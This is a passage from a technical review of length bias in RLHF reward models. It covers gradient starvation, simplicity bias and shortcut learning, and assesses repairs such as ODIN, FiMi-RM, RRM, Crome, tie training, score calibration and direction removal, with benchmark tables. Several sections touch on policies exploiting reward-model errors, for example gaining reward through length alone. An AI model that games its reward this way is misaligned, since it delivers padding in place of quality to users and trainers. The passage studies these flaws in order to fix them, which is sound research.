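Training may also stop before the weights settle. At the start, each feature's weight changes in proportion to the mean difference in that feature between preferred and rejected responses, so length gains weight immediately if preferred responses are longer on average. Suppose the true weights are 1 for quality and 0 for length, and the two features have a correlation of 0.75. In the linear approximation, the length weight rises to 0.31 when the quality weight is only 0.59, then falls back to zero. A developer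 who stops training near that peak keeps most of the weight on length. A penalty on large weights can also leave some weight on length, because weights of 0.5 and 0.5 have half the sum of squares of weights of 1 and 0.

### What the simulations tested

The experiments in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* do find spurious weights, but each departs in some way from the conditions under which the preference loss can tell quality from its correlates. Three simulations tracked the weights of a linear model through training.

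In one of these, simulated raters used only the causal features, so the spurious weights should end at zero, apart from sampling error. The weights rose above the formula's prediction and then drifted down, but were still above it after 15,000 steps. The paper attributes the gap to margins growing too large for the approximation. But the weights would also rise and then fall on their way to zero, so the run may have ended too soon.

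In another, the raters used the spurious features as well, so a lasting weight on them was correct. The remaining simulation had no raters and drew the differences between preferred and rejected responses directly from a normal distribution with a nonzero mean μ. The weights approached the nonzero values that the formula predicts. But such data are statistically identical to the choices of Bradley–Terry raters whose weights are 2C⁻¹μ, where C is the covariance matrix of the differences. Unless μ satisfies a special condition, those raters reward or penalise the spurious features too, so the model recovered a preference that was implicit in the simulated data.

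The result of a separate experiment on deployment is harder to explain. The listed settings are labels that depend only on causal features, a correlation of 0.75, and up to 50,000 training pairs. When the researchers reversed the sign of the spurious features, accuracy levelled off just below chance. With that much data, a logistic regression on such labels should put almost no weight on the spurious features, and its accuracy should survive the reversal. Elsewhere, the same appendix describes labels that depend on all the features, which might explain the result if these labels were used here too. The paper doesn't address the inconsistency.

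The neural network experiment resembles the noisy-quality example. A hidden quality score determined which response was better, and the network received a scrambled mixture of features related to that score. Ten causal features each measured quality with a noise level of 1.0, while one shortcut feature had a noise level of 0.15 and a coefficient of 6 on quality. If the errors are independent, estimating quality from the average of the ten causal features gives an error of about 0.3, and estimating it from the shortcut gives an error of about 0.025. Any method trained to predict the labels well will therefore use the shortcut.

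Accuracy on pairs with the spurious correlation reversed stayed near 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. This is good evidence that adding data doesn't remove a bias when a spurious feature measures quality better than the causal features do. It doesn't show that the preference loss leads a model to favor spurious features when the causal ones measure quality equally well.

The last experiment trained a one-billion-parameter language model to recommend one of two hotels. Which hotel was better depended on price, distance, star rating and sometimes amenities. Seven irrelevant details, including the building's age and street number, tracked the hotel's overall utility with a correlation strength of 0.99. The model chose correctly 92% of the time on data similar to its training data, 74% when the irrelevant details no longer tracked utility, and 64% when they tracked it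 in reverse.

Here the data had almost no overlap, and the researchers trained on 5,000 pairs for a single pass. Even in the simple two-feature model, that many pairs would leave a standard error of 0.20 on the spurious weight, compared with 0.03 if the features were uncorrelated. The irrelevant details were also easier to use than the relevant ones, because each indicated utility directly, whereas the model would otherwise have had to infer it from several facts. The result is a realistic warning about training on such data, but it can't show what would happen with unlimited data.

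### Artefacts that don't depend on the prompt

RRM is a method published in 2025 for training more robust reward models. It is based on the related argument that training on pairs of responses to the same prompt makes it hard for the loss to separate quality that depends on the prompt, such as relevance, from artefacts that don't, such as length and format. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* describes RRM as a causal approach that adds neutral pairs to the training data.

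With unlimited data, this claim fails in the same favourable case as the theorem. Suppose raters care only about how well a response answers its prompt, and some pairs contain a short relevant response and a long irrelevant one. Raters will prefer the short one, so the labels on those pairs separate relevance from length, even though both responses are to the same prompt. A reward model that can recognise relevance should then learn to give no credit for length.

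The argument is much stronger when relevance hardly varies. Language models rarely answer off topic, so both responses in a typical pair are relevant to the prompt. A reward model could fit the labels well by scoring only grammar, tone and length, without connecting the response to the prompt. Training would not teach it to give a lower score to a polished answer to a different question. The data lack overlap because they contain no off-topic responses, and more pairs of the same kind would not fix this. Singhal and colleagues' mismatched answers, described earlier, supply some of the missing variation.

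Whether a property depends on the prompt also doesn't determine whether it is causal or spurious. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar include style and length among the features that may affect a response's reward, although anyone can measure them without reading the prompt. Correct grammar can also be judged without the prompt, and most developers want a reward model to value it. Conversely, repeating the user's details back to them depends entirely on the prompt but may add nothing.

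### Correlation is not the right test

Ordinary training minimises the average error on data from one source. In *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, Fokoué (2026) makes the broader claim that such training will use spurious features unless the data contain no spurious correlations. His proof is that a feature correlated with the outcome reduces the error, so training will exploit it.

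A feature that correlates with the labels reduces the error only if it adds information to the features that the model already uses. In the example at the start of this section, length correlates strongly with the labels but adds no information once the model measures quality. Correlation alone therefore doesn't establish Fokoué's conclusion, though the conclusion becomes plausible when a model can't measure all the causal features, which is probably the normal situation for reward models.

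Researchers can make a similar mistake when they set a goal for a repaired reward model. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* proposes that a robust reward should be statistically independent of non-causal factors such as length, and explains this as insensitivity to them. But a reward can be insensitive to length without being independent of it. If quality and length have a correlation of 0.5, a reward equal to true quality also has a correlation of 0.5 with length, even though changing the length alone would not change the reward.

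To pass the test, a reward would have to remove the part of quality that length predicts. In the example where both have a variance of one, that leaves

reward = quality − 0.5 × length

This reward is uncorrelated with length across ordinary responses, but adding one unit of padding to an answer lowers its score by 0.5 without changing its quality. It also ranks a short mediocre answer above a longer and slightly better one. A developer who selected reward models for zero correlation with length would choose this one over a model that measured quality perfectly.

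## Why training favours features that are easy to learn

With enough data and a good measure of quality, the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when the reward model gives length only the weight that raters give it. But training approaches this minimum in many small steps, and the early ones favour whichever features change the score fastest.

### What one step does

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of a response's features, with weights θ. For one preference pair, let Δ be the features of the preferred response minus those of the rejected one. The margin is m = θ · Δ and the loss is −ln σ(m). The derivative of the loss with respect to m is −(1 − σ(m)), and the derivative of m with respect to θ is Δ, so the chain rule gives

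gradient = −(1 − σ(m)) × Δ

Each training step moves the weights against the gradient by adding a small multiple of (1 − σ(m)) × Δ. The feature difference, Δ, determines which weights change, and one minus the predicted probability, 1 − σ(m), determines how much.

If all the weights start at zero, every margin is zero and every pair has a factor of 0.5. The first step over the whole dataset therefore follows the average feature difference (*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*), so length can gain weight early even if raters ignore it.

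The factor then changes as the model learns. The table shows its value when length is the only feature with any weight so far.

| Size of the margin due to length | Factor if the longer response was preferred | Factor if the shorter response was preferred |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

Once length alone gives a pair a margin of 2, the pair has less than a quarter of its original influence on training. Its responses may also differ in quality, but the model learns little more from them because it already predicts the label.

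Pairs in which the shorter response won become more influential, so the outcome depends on how common they are. Suppose they make up 12% of the data, every pair has the same difference in length, and the preferred response is always better by the same amount. Length then stops gaining weight at a margin of 2, where the two kinds of pairs balance and the gradient for quality is still 42% of its original size. If only 1% of pairs favour the shorter response, length stops gaining weight at a margin of 4.6, where the gradient for quality is down to 4% of its original size.

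Features also differ in how strongly they appear in the network's internal representation. Suppose the better response is longer in every pair, and the difference in length is represented by a number three times as large as the difference in quality. Each training step then changes the length weight three times as much as the quality weight, and each unit of length weight moves the margin three times as far, so length's contribution to the margin grows nine times as fast as quality's. When the margin reaches 2, length supplies 1.8 of it and quality 0.2. If the model then compares a short correct answer with a long wrong one, with differences of the same size, it scores the wrong answer 1.6 higher.

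### Gradient starvation and simplicity bias

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for cases in which frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) defined it more generally, so that one feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. They proved that this happens with two features of unequal strength that occur in some of the same examples. The proof covers logistic loss with a penalty on large weights, in networks so wide that their output is almost linear in their parameters. The Bradley–Terry loss is logistic loss applied to differences between responses, so the same reasoning should hold for a linear reward model.

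Their simplest experiment had two classes of points in a plane. In one version, the network needed both coordinates to separate the classes, and it learned a curved boundary. The researchers then moved the classes slightly apart, so that a straight line could just separate them, and the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, a different optimiser, a different architecture and several standard forms of regularisation did not restore the curved boundary. Penalising large outputs did restore it, which supports their explanation, because the penalty stops the margins from growing so large that the gradient nearly vanishes.

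Pezeshki and colleagues note that starvation can also be useful, because learning less about weaker features can prevent overfitting if the dominant feature remains reliable after deployment.

Related experiments help explain which feature a network learns first. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) treats a feature as simpler if the boundary needed to classify examples with it has fewer straight pieces. In one test, each image had a handwritten digit above a photograph of a car or truck, and either part indicated the label. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit, and swapping the photographs at random did not affect their predictions. Yet one of these networks reached 95.4% accuracy when it had only the photographs to learn from.

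The preference for simple features persisted even when they were less accurate. In another dataset, one simple feature could predict 95% of labels and each of several complex features could predict all of them. Networks trained without the simple feature learned the complex ones perfectly, but networks trained with it reached about 95% accuracy on new data using only that feature. Their accuracy on the training data was 98% or more, so they must have fitted many of the examples that the simple feature could not predict, but in ways that did not generalise.

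Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, rigorously defined the bias and showed it in networks with one hidden layer. Length probably counts as simple under any such definition, since "longer is better" is a much simpler rule than one for checking a proof. But those networks were trained from scratch. A reward model starts from a language model that has already learned a great deal about content, so some judgments of quality may be as easy for it to learn as length.

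### When the order of learning matters

In a linear model, the order in which features gain weight doesn't have to affect the result. If the labels are noisy and the features don't always vary together, the loss has a single lowest point, which training will reach from any starting weights. If some set of weights fits every pair, the loss has no lowest point and the weights keep growing. Shah and colleagues note that earlier work proved linear networks still converge in this case, to the boundary with the widest gap between the classes.

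Training can take a long time to reach that result. If quality and length have a correlation of ρ, as in the linear approximation from the previous section, training learns the sum of their weights at a rate proportional to 1 + ρ and the difference between them at a rate proportional to 1 − ρ. The sum settles seven times as fast as the difference when the correlation is 0.75, and 19 times as fast when it is 0.9. The model soon learns that long, good answers are preferred, but it learns much more slowly which of the two properties matters.

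Reward-model training often stops before this process would finish. Singhal and colleagues trained until accuracy on held-out data stopped rising, usually after one or two passes through the data. They cite earlier work that found a single pass best for avoiding overfitting. But length usually helps predict the held-out labels too, so accuracy may level off while the model still gives length too much weight.

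Even unlimited training doesn't guarantee that a deep network will learn to measure quality well. The loss can have many low points, and the network must also learn to compute the features it uses. If length already explains most of the labels, the gradient for improving a weak measure of quality is small.

### A shortcut that suppresses the real feature

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves that this can happen in a small nonlinear network. Each input is a list of d values, each +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two values differ and −1 if they match, a rule known as exclusive or (XOR). Neither of these values predicts the label alone, so the network has to learn how they combine. The third value is the shortcut, which equals the label in all but a fraction λ of the examples. The other values are noise.

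The network has one hidden layer, and stochastic gradient descent (SGD) trains it on a fresh batch of examples at each step. An earlier proof had shown that such a network can learn XOR when there is no shortcut. With the shortcut, training goes through three phases:

1. In a very short first phase, the two layers' weights for the shortcut come to have matching signs in every neuron, so that each neuron pushes the prediction in the shortcut's direction.
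2. The shortcut's weights then grow exponentially. The XOR feature can grow too, but with a head start smaller by a factor of about √d. By the end of this phase, the network's predictions nearly always follow the shortcut.
3. For most of training, the margins on ordinary examples are large, so the gradient is small. The shortcut grows more slowly, and its size now suppresses the growth of the XOR feature.

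At the end of training, accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut works and 0% on those where it fails, even after about as much training as the network would need to learn XOR without the shortcut.

The theorem requires an extreme correlation, in which λ is far below 1/log d and so shrinks towards zero as inputs get longer. With a fixed share of exceptions, the shortcut's growth can reverse and the XOR feature can catch up. LaBonte and Muthukumar show this in simulations and in a simplified analysis of one neuron. The shortcut stops growing when the margin reaches ln((1 − λ)/λ), the same balance as in the example with preference pairs. The XOR feature then grows at a rate of

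2λ(1 − λ) × ln((1 − λ)/λ)

which is 0.40 when 10% of examples are exceptions, 0.09 when 1% are and 0.014 when 0.1% are. In the simulations that learned XOR, the network kept the shortcut as well, with some neurons specialising in each.

Ordinary preference data are far from the extreme case. The shorter response won 37% to 44% of the time in the three datasets Singhal and colleagues studied, so the theorem gives no reason to expect length to suppress quality throughout training. It may apply better to particular kinds of responses, such as heavily formatted ones, if almost none of them lost in the data. The theorem also assumes error-free labels and a network with no pretraining, and neither assumption holds for reward models.

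### Training dynamics in reward models

The most direct evidence from reward models comes from Singhal and colleagues, who followed individual preference pairs through five passes of training. They averaged each pair's margin over the last four passes, grouped pairs with similar averages, and calculated how often the longer response was the preferred one in each group.

Most pairs stayed close to a margin of zero, so the reward models learned little about them. When the margin was large, the model had usually favoured the longer response, whether or not it was the one labelled as preferred. The pattern was strongest for WebGPT, where almost none of the gain in reward from PPO was independent of length.

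The researchers conclude that reward models rely too much on a small set of easy pairs that favour longer responses. When they removed the easy pairs from RLCD, the model's margins clustered closer to zero, like those for WebGPT. This suggests that the model had difficulty learning anything else from the remaining pairs.

These results fit a preference for easy features better than they fit gradient starvation. A pair with a margin near zero still has a factor of about 0.5, so it has lost none of its influence. If most pairs stay there, the model isn't short of gradient. More likely, the labels are too noisy, or quality is too hard to recognise, for the model to learn a useful rule from those gradients. Singhal and colleagues describe length bias as a symptom of failing to learn clear features from most of the data.

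Their analysis also doesn't establish which features the model learned first. They left out the first pass to reduce noise, and any reward model with a strong length bias will have large margins that correlate with length, whatever caused the bias.

Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, examined the other part of the gradient, the feature difference. In a real reward model, this corresponds to the distance between the two responses in the network's final internal representation. For the layer that outputs the score, the size of the update is exactly

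(1 − σ(m)) × distance

and for the rest of the network, under a smoothness assumption, the distance sets an upper limit. Measurements confirmed that among pairs with nearly the same margin, those further apart produced larger gradients. Reasoning pairs, such as a working program and a copy with one logical error, were the closest together and produced the smallest gradients. A reward model can therefore learn slowly from the pairs that depend most on correctness, even when it ranks them wrongly.

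Dividing each pair's loss by this distance raised accuracy on reasoning by an average of about five percentage points across four combinations of model and dataset. This is good evidence that small distances had been holding back learning, but weaker evidence about length, because responses can be far apart for good reasons, as when one refuses a dangerous request and the other complies.

In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) tracked reward models' dependence on style during training. They used fixed rules to remove features such as formatting and verbosity from the preferred responses, then measured how much the reward margins changed. They gave pairs with large changes less weight in the loss. Accuracy on the hard subset of RM-Bench fell from 41.3% to 38.5% when they calculated these weights once, before training, but rose to 50.0% when they kept recalculating them during training.

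They infer that dependence on style emerges during training. That is plausible, but the scores of an untrained reward model mean little, so weights based on them would probably fail anyway. Weights calculated once after a short warm-up are a more informative test, and they also did slightly worse than ordinary training, at 40.2%. The pairs that depend on style may change as training continues.

### Does weakening style help a model learn quality?

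If learning to reward style leaves a reward model with less gradient for learning to judge quality, then training that reduces its reliance on style should also make it better at judging quality. RM-Bench's normal subset can test this because both answers have the same style, so a preference for style gives no advantage there. Such a preference raises accuracy in the easy subset and lowers it in the hard one.

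The table compares standard training with three changes to it. Continual reweighting comes from *DynaCF*, and distance correction from *When Distance Distracts*. The third change comes from *Patterning in Practice*, in which Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) estimated how each training pair affected accuracy on the three subsets, then retrained with weights chosen to raise accuracy on the hard subset and lower it on the easy one.

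| Reward model and training | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, standard | 91.3% | 74.4% | 41.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, continual reweighting | 91.1% | 78.2% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, standard | 90.3% | 76.6% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, continual reweighting | 90.4% | 78.0% | 54.4% |
| Model from *When Distance Distracts*, standard | 84.6% | 59.5% | 29.5% |
| The same model, distance correction | 83.8% | 60.7% | 32.5% |
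| Gemma 2 9B, standard | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B, weights from *Patterning in Practice* | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% |

Accuracy on the normal subset rose by 3.8 points for the smaller Qwen model and by a little over one point in two other cases, as expected if starvation were part of the problem. For Gemma, it fell slightly, and a large gain on the hard subset came with an equally large loss on the easy one. That model had become less dependent on style but no better at recognising correct answers. Starvation may therefore explain part of the problem in some reward models, but weakening a shortcut doesn't guarantee that the model will learn to recognise quality instead.

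### Scale and pretraining

Larger models may recognise quality more easily. With the same preference data and standard training, the gap between the easy and hard subsets was 50 points for Qwen3-4B and 40.5 for Qwen3-8B. The comparison is imperfect because the limit on text length during training was also twice as high for the larger model. Singhal and colleagues found that going from 7 to 13 billion parameters improved accuracy only slightly on their older datasets, but they did not report whether it reduced the correlation with length.

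Wang and colleagues argue that style bias arises from the training data and the learning process together. When they reused the weights calculated for Gemma 2 9B to train the 2B and 27B models in the same family, the bias fell in both, but the weights worked only partly on Llama 3.1 8B. The pairs that teach a model to rely on style therefore seem to be similar across model sizes but to differ more between families, perhaps because pretraining makes different features easy to learn.

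## What attempted repairs reveal about the cause

Researchers have tried to remove length bias by changing a reward model's loss, its training data or its weights after training. Each repair also tests an explanation of the bias. If a reward model overvalues length because its data contain too few comparisons between short good answers and long bad ones, adding such comparisons should help. If it relies on length because it detects quality poorly, removing that reliance should make it worse at ranking ordinary responses, unless the repair also helps it detect quality.

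A repair can also succeed without revealing the cause. A per-token penalty shortens answers whether the raters, the data or the optimiser made them long.

### Giving length its own score

An early proposal, *Loose lips sink ships* (2023), was to separate the features behind length bias from the rest and send them to different parts of the reward model. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, use a simpler design. Their reward model has two final layers, called heads, which read the same internal representation. One outputs a quality score and the other a length score. The Bradley–Terry loss applies to the sum of the two scores, and training also minimises

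|correlation(quality score, length)| − correlation(length score, length)

Training pushes the quality score's correlation with length towards zero and the length score's towards one. The developers then discard the length head and use only the quality score for reinforcement learning.

*ODIN* compares the best win scores at each answer length across many policies trained with different settings, so that a judge's preference for long answers cannot decide the result. Policies trained with ODIN did better at a given length than those trained with a standard reward model, even when the standard model had a length penalty or a cap on the reward and the researchers spent more effort tuning it. A stronger KL penalty also limited length, but it lowered the win score. *Beyond Reward Hacking*, by Wang and colleagues, penalises statistical dependence between reward and length, and this also gave better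 results than a standard reward model with a length penalty.

ODIN's success suggests that a single linear layer can capture much of the dependence on length. But the quality head may not measure quality alone. If raters cared only about quality in the earlier example, where quality and length have a correlation of 0.5, ODIN would split quality into a length score of 0.5 × length and a quality score of quality − 0.5 × length. Discarding the length head would leave the same reward that penalised padding in that example, even though an ordinary reward model would have had no length bias.

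### A curve instead of a line

ODIN's correlation term measures only linear relationships, so Kangwen Zhao and colleagues fit a curve in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*. They first train a standard reward model, then train a small network to predict its scores from response length alone. In the last stage, training alternates between the two models every eight steps. The small network keeps learning how the score depends on length, while the reward model learns to predict the preference labels without correlating with the small network's output.

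The fitted curve rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and sometimes fell slightly. A similar pattern appeared in the French votes, where extra length helped short answers most. Some of the curve may therefore reflect content missing from very short answers, an omission that a reward model should penalise.

The researchers compared their method, FiMi-RM, with ODIN and a length penalty, using the same Anthropic preference data and two base models. They also used each reward model to pick the best of eight responses, then used GPT-4 to compare the chosen response with the starting model's answer. The win rates below adjust for length.

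| Base model and method | Accuracy, longer response preferred | Accuracy, shorter response preferred | Overall accuracy | Win rate | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, standard | 80.7% | 56.9% | 70.1% | 68.3% | 148 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, length penalty | 79.8% | 59.0% | 70.5% | 69.2% | 144 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ODIN | 78.6% | 59.5% | 70.1% | 71.4% | 115 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, FiMi-RM | 73.6% | 65.7% | 69.8% | 72.6% | 125 |
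| Gemma 2 9B, standard | 80.9% | 47.6% | 66.4% | 62.9% | 179 |
| Gemma 2 9B, length penalty | 79.4% | 51.8% | 67.3% | 62.7% | 158 |
| Gemma 2 9B, ODIN | 76.8% | 56.7% | 67.8% | 63.5% | 168 |
| Gemma 2 9B, FiMi-RM | 69.1% | 66.4% | 67.3% | 66.7% | 123 |

Removing the influence of length barely lowered overall accuracy for Qwen and slightly raised it for Gemma. If length had helped predict the labels, removing its influence should have lowered accuracy. The Gemma result therefore suggests that the standard model may have given length more weight than the labels justified, which would make training the cause rather than the raters. The evidence is weak because the test set has only about 5,000 pairs and the gains are about one point.

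Zhao and colleagues also treat similar accuracy in the first two columns as a sign of success, but a perfect judge of quality could have very different accuracies there. For example, the longer response might be better in 800 of 1,200 pairs and the shorter one in the other 400, with raters mislabeling a quarter of each group.

| Labelled as preferred | Correct labels | Wrong labels | Perfect judge agrees with label |
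|---|---|---|---|
| Longer response | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| Shorter response | 300 | 200 | 60% |

The longer response wins 58% of these comparisons, the same share as in the real test set. The perfect judge is 26 points less accurate on pairs the shorter response won than on pairs the longer one won, a slightly larger gap than the standard Qwen model's. The gap arises because a larger share of the pairs the shorter response won are mislabeled. Training this judge until the two accuracies matched would make it worse.

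This doesn't mean the standard models were unbiased. The length-adjusted win rates are better evidence that FiMi-RM helped, although differences of a point or two between methods mean little. The researchers themselves question whether human preferences are uncorrelated with length, since people often value detail.

### Supplying the missing comparisons

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, make up for the lack of off-topic responses in preference data by borrowing responses from other prompts.

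Take a prompt with its two responses and add two responses from each of two other prompts. The six responses make 15 pairs:

- One is the original pair, which keeps its label.
- Eight contain one on-topic response, which the researchers mark as preferred even if it lost its original comparison.
- Six contain only off-topic responses, which they mark as ties.

Many of the borrowed responses won their original comparisons and still have whatever length and formatting helped them win. They lose or tie in the new pairs, so those features predict the label less well.

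For a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B, this raised accuracy on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, from 80.6% to 84.2%. The researchers then used DPO to train one policy with each reward model. The policy trained with the standard reward model scored 33.5% on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, and the one trained with the new reward model scored 52.5%. The policy's score thus rose by many more points than the reward model's accuracy, as we would expect if the repair removed errors that optimisation exploits. But the new pairs also train the reward model directly on relevance, so less dependence on length and formatting may explain only part of the gain.

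The ties also leave a loophole. They teach the reward model that length earns nothing when both responses are off topic, and a network can learn this while still rewarding length in relevant answers. For example, it could compute

score = relevance × (1 + 0.5 × length)

where relevance is one for an on-topic response and zero for any other. This score fits all 14 new pairs and still gives a padded answer a bonus.

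Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, close this loophole with two kinds of pairs, one with similar content but different lengths and one with similar lengths but different content. In a linear reward model, a pair that differs only in length or only in quality changes only the weight on that feature. The researchers report less length bias and policies that write more concisely. This is the most direct remedy for a lack of overlap, but someone must decide which texts have similar content, which is also a difficulty with edited pairs.

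### Teaching the model what quality is

In Crome, a method from Srivastava and colleagues, a language model lists the attributes that make an answer good, such as factuality and relevance. It then rewrites existing answers to improve or damage one attribute at a time. The better version in each pair becomes the preferred response.

These rewrites can introduce a length bias of their own, because a clearer version of an answer may also be longer. Crome therefore reuses the same two versions with an unrelated question and marks them as a tie. The loss for a tie with margin m is

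−½ [ln σ(m) + ln σ(−m)]

which is lowest when m is zero. The extra clarity earns credit when it helps to answer the question, while the extra length earns none when neither version is relevant. Crome also includes ties made from the original preference pairs, and keeps only those new pairs that an ordinary reward model ranks wrongly or is unsure about.

The researchers trained standard, RRM and Crome reward models on UltraFeedback. The table shows the average RewardBench accuracy of those that use the Bradley–Terry loss.

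| Base model | Standard | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 79.1% | 83.5% | 85.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.7% | 78.2% | 80.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 65.5% | 67.0% | 72.5% |

Crome outscored RRM mainly on safety, by 6 to 11 points, and on reasoning, by 1 to 10 points. On difficult chat prompts, it did better than RRM with only one of the three base models. Its advantage therefore seems to come more from detecting quality better than from relying less on style. This still matters for length bias, because length is less useful as a proxy when a reward model can detect quality directly.

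Training with ties also made Crome models more robust to rewording than training only on the improved and damaged answers. Paraphrases are a simpler source of ties, but the researchers warn that a paraphrase can accidentally change the content. If it does, the tie label trains the reward model to ignore a real difference.

RRM's results also show why gains from different papers aren't comparable. With Gemma 2 9B and a reward model that compares two responses directly, RRM improved accuracy by 3.5 points in its own paper but by 1.3 points in the comparison with Crome.

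### Training on ties

*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* proposes tie training to counter the spurious weights it predicts. This method adds pairs of equally good responses that differ in a spurious feature, such as length, and randomly labels one response in each pair as preferred. It uses the ordinary loss unchanged. Random labels don't favour either length, whereas always preferring the shorter response would teach the model a new bias.

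The earlier example of a reward model that measures quality poorly shows how this works. There, length got a weight of 0.29. Suppose we add one tie for every ordinary pair, with length differences of the same typical size and no difference in measured quality. The equations for the weight a on measured quality and the weight b on length become

2a + 0.5b = 1

0.5a + 2b = 0.5

The ties double the coefficient of b in the second equation from 1 to 2. The length weight falls from 0.29 to 0.13, and the weight on measured quality rises from 0.43 to 0.47. Adding more ties moves the length weight closer to zero but does not make the measurement of quality any less noisy.

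Ties would also reduce the length weight if raters rewarded length, because the random labels would dilute the raters' preference. If raters ignore length and the model has unlimited data and measures quality perfectly, the weight is already zero and ties change nothing. So when tie training works, it shows that the reward model depended on the feature, but not whether the dependence came from the raters, noise or too little data.

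In the neural network experiment described earlier, accuracy on pairs with the spurious correlation reversed stayed near 25% however much ordinary data the network was trained on. When ties made up a quarter of the training data, accuracy rose to about 70%. The network could evidently have used the causal features, but the ordinary pairs provided too little training signal for it to do so.

In the hotel experiment, ties raised the language model's accuracy from 74% to 83% when the irrelevant details were no longer correlated with utility, and from 64% to 87% when they were negatively correlated with it. Accuracy on familiar data stayed at 92%. A model that ignored the details completely should score about the same on all three tests if they are equally hard. The remaining differences may reflect some dependence on the details, but the tests probably also differ in difficulty, since the model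 did better when the details were misleading than when they were uninformative.

Moya and colleagues later asked which ties are worth adding. When a tie appears with both possible labels, the strength of its push on the spurious weights is proportional to

tanh(|m| / 2)

where m is the margin that the current model gives the pair. A tie with a margin of 2 pushes about 15 times as hard as one with a margin of 0.1, if the responses differ by the same amount. A tie that the model already scores equally has no effect. The researchers therefore train a model on the ordinary data, score a pool of candidate ties, and keep those with the largest margins. They then train a new model on the ordinary data and the selected ties.

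With 500 ties, this raised accuracy on hotels with reversed details to 92.1%, compared with 74.6% for ties chosen at random. In the emoji experiment, where emojis now appeared more often in the less safe response, accuracy was 68.4%, compared with 59.3% for random ties. Accuracy may be lower there because a one-billion-parameter model has difficulty judging safety. Reducing its dependence on emojis doesn't teach it which response is safer.

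In both experiments, researchers changed features that were easy to isolate. In one they replaced seven fields in a hotel's profile, and in the other they deleted every emoji. Padding is much harder to isolate, and Moya and colleagues leave open how to construct reliable ties from natural preference data.

### Correcting the scores

Retraining is expensive, and many developers use reward models that someone else trained. In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) instead correct the scores of a finished model. For each response, their method fits a straight line relating score to length among the responses closest to it in length, giving the nearest lengths the most weight. It repeats the fit with less weight on outliers, then subtracts the line's value at that length from the original score. Because the line can differ at each length, the correction can follow a curved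 relationship between length and score.

Suppose responses of about 200 words score 1.5 on average and responses of about 400 words score 2.5. A 200-word response that scores 2.0 gets a calibrated score of 0.5, while a 400-word response that scores 2.8 gets 0.3. The shorter response now ranks higher because it exceeds the average for its length by more.

Calibration treats every association between score and length as bias. It also pools responses to different prompts, although best-of-n only compares responses to the same prompt. Fein and colleagues tested whether this matters by comparing calibration with their own method, which removes a direction from the model's internal representation, on their five reward models. The table shows averages over the five models, with correlations as absolute values.

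| Measure | Original | Calibrated | Direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with length within a prompt, AlpacaEval | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Length-controlled win rate against original, AlpacaEval | – | 49.7% | 51.1% |
| Correlation with length within a question, mathematics | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Accuracy of best-of-64, mathematics | 62.1% | 61.2% | 62.8% |

Calibration reduced the correlation across all AlpacaEval prompts from 0.32 to 0.04, as intended. But it slightly increased the average correlation within prompts, and for three reward models it turned a preference for longer responses into a preference for shorter ones. In the smallest Skywork model, the correlation went from +0.09 to −0.23.

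On mathematics, calibration created a preference for longer solutions in the four newer models, which had almost none before. One likely reason is that hard questions have longer solutions and more wrong answers. Long solutions then score badly across the dataset, so the correction raises their scores, even in comparisons between two solutions to the same question.

Fein and colleagues' method did better on all four measures, but nearly all of its gain in mathematics came from the old DeBERTa reward model, which improved from 32.8% to 36.4%. None of the other models changed by more than 0.2 points.

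### Removing a direction

Their method starts with the concise and verbose mathematics solutions described earlier. They average the reward model's final internal representations of the verbose solutions, subtract the average for the concise ones, and scale the result to length one. This gives a direction p that stands for verbosity. To score a new response with representation h, they first remove the part of h that lies along p:

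h′ = h − (p · h) p

The final layer then scores h′. If this layer is linear, the edit has the same effect as removing p from its weights, so a developer needs to calculate it only once.

A direction found using grade-school math problems also worked on other tasks. On RewardBench 2, it reduced the DeBERTa model's correlation between score and length from 0.61 to 0.07. Average accuracy across the five models fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

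This suggests that reward models represent length in a simple way, and further tests support the idea. A linear classifier could separate the four newer models' representations of long and short solutions almost perfectly. Removing a single direction reduced its performance to close to chance in one model and to well below its original level in the others. The smallest model kept the most information about length, so it probably represents length along several directions.

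FiMi-RM's curved relationship is compatible with this result. A network can compute a curved function of word count, such as its square, and store the value along one direction. But the verbose solutions were almost three times as long as the concise ones, so it isn't surprising that a classifier could separate them. The right direction may also depend on the task, since the researchers built new directions from AlpacaEval responses for their best-of-64 tests on that benchmark.

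The DeBERTa results are the clearest evidence of what caused the model's bias. The edit reduced its accuracy on verbose correct solutions from 83.7% to 46.6%, about the same as on concise ones, so its apparent skill had come from length. This fits Singhal and colleagues' view that length bias is a symptom of failing to learn what makes a response good, since removing the bias left the model still unable to identify correct solutions reliably.

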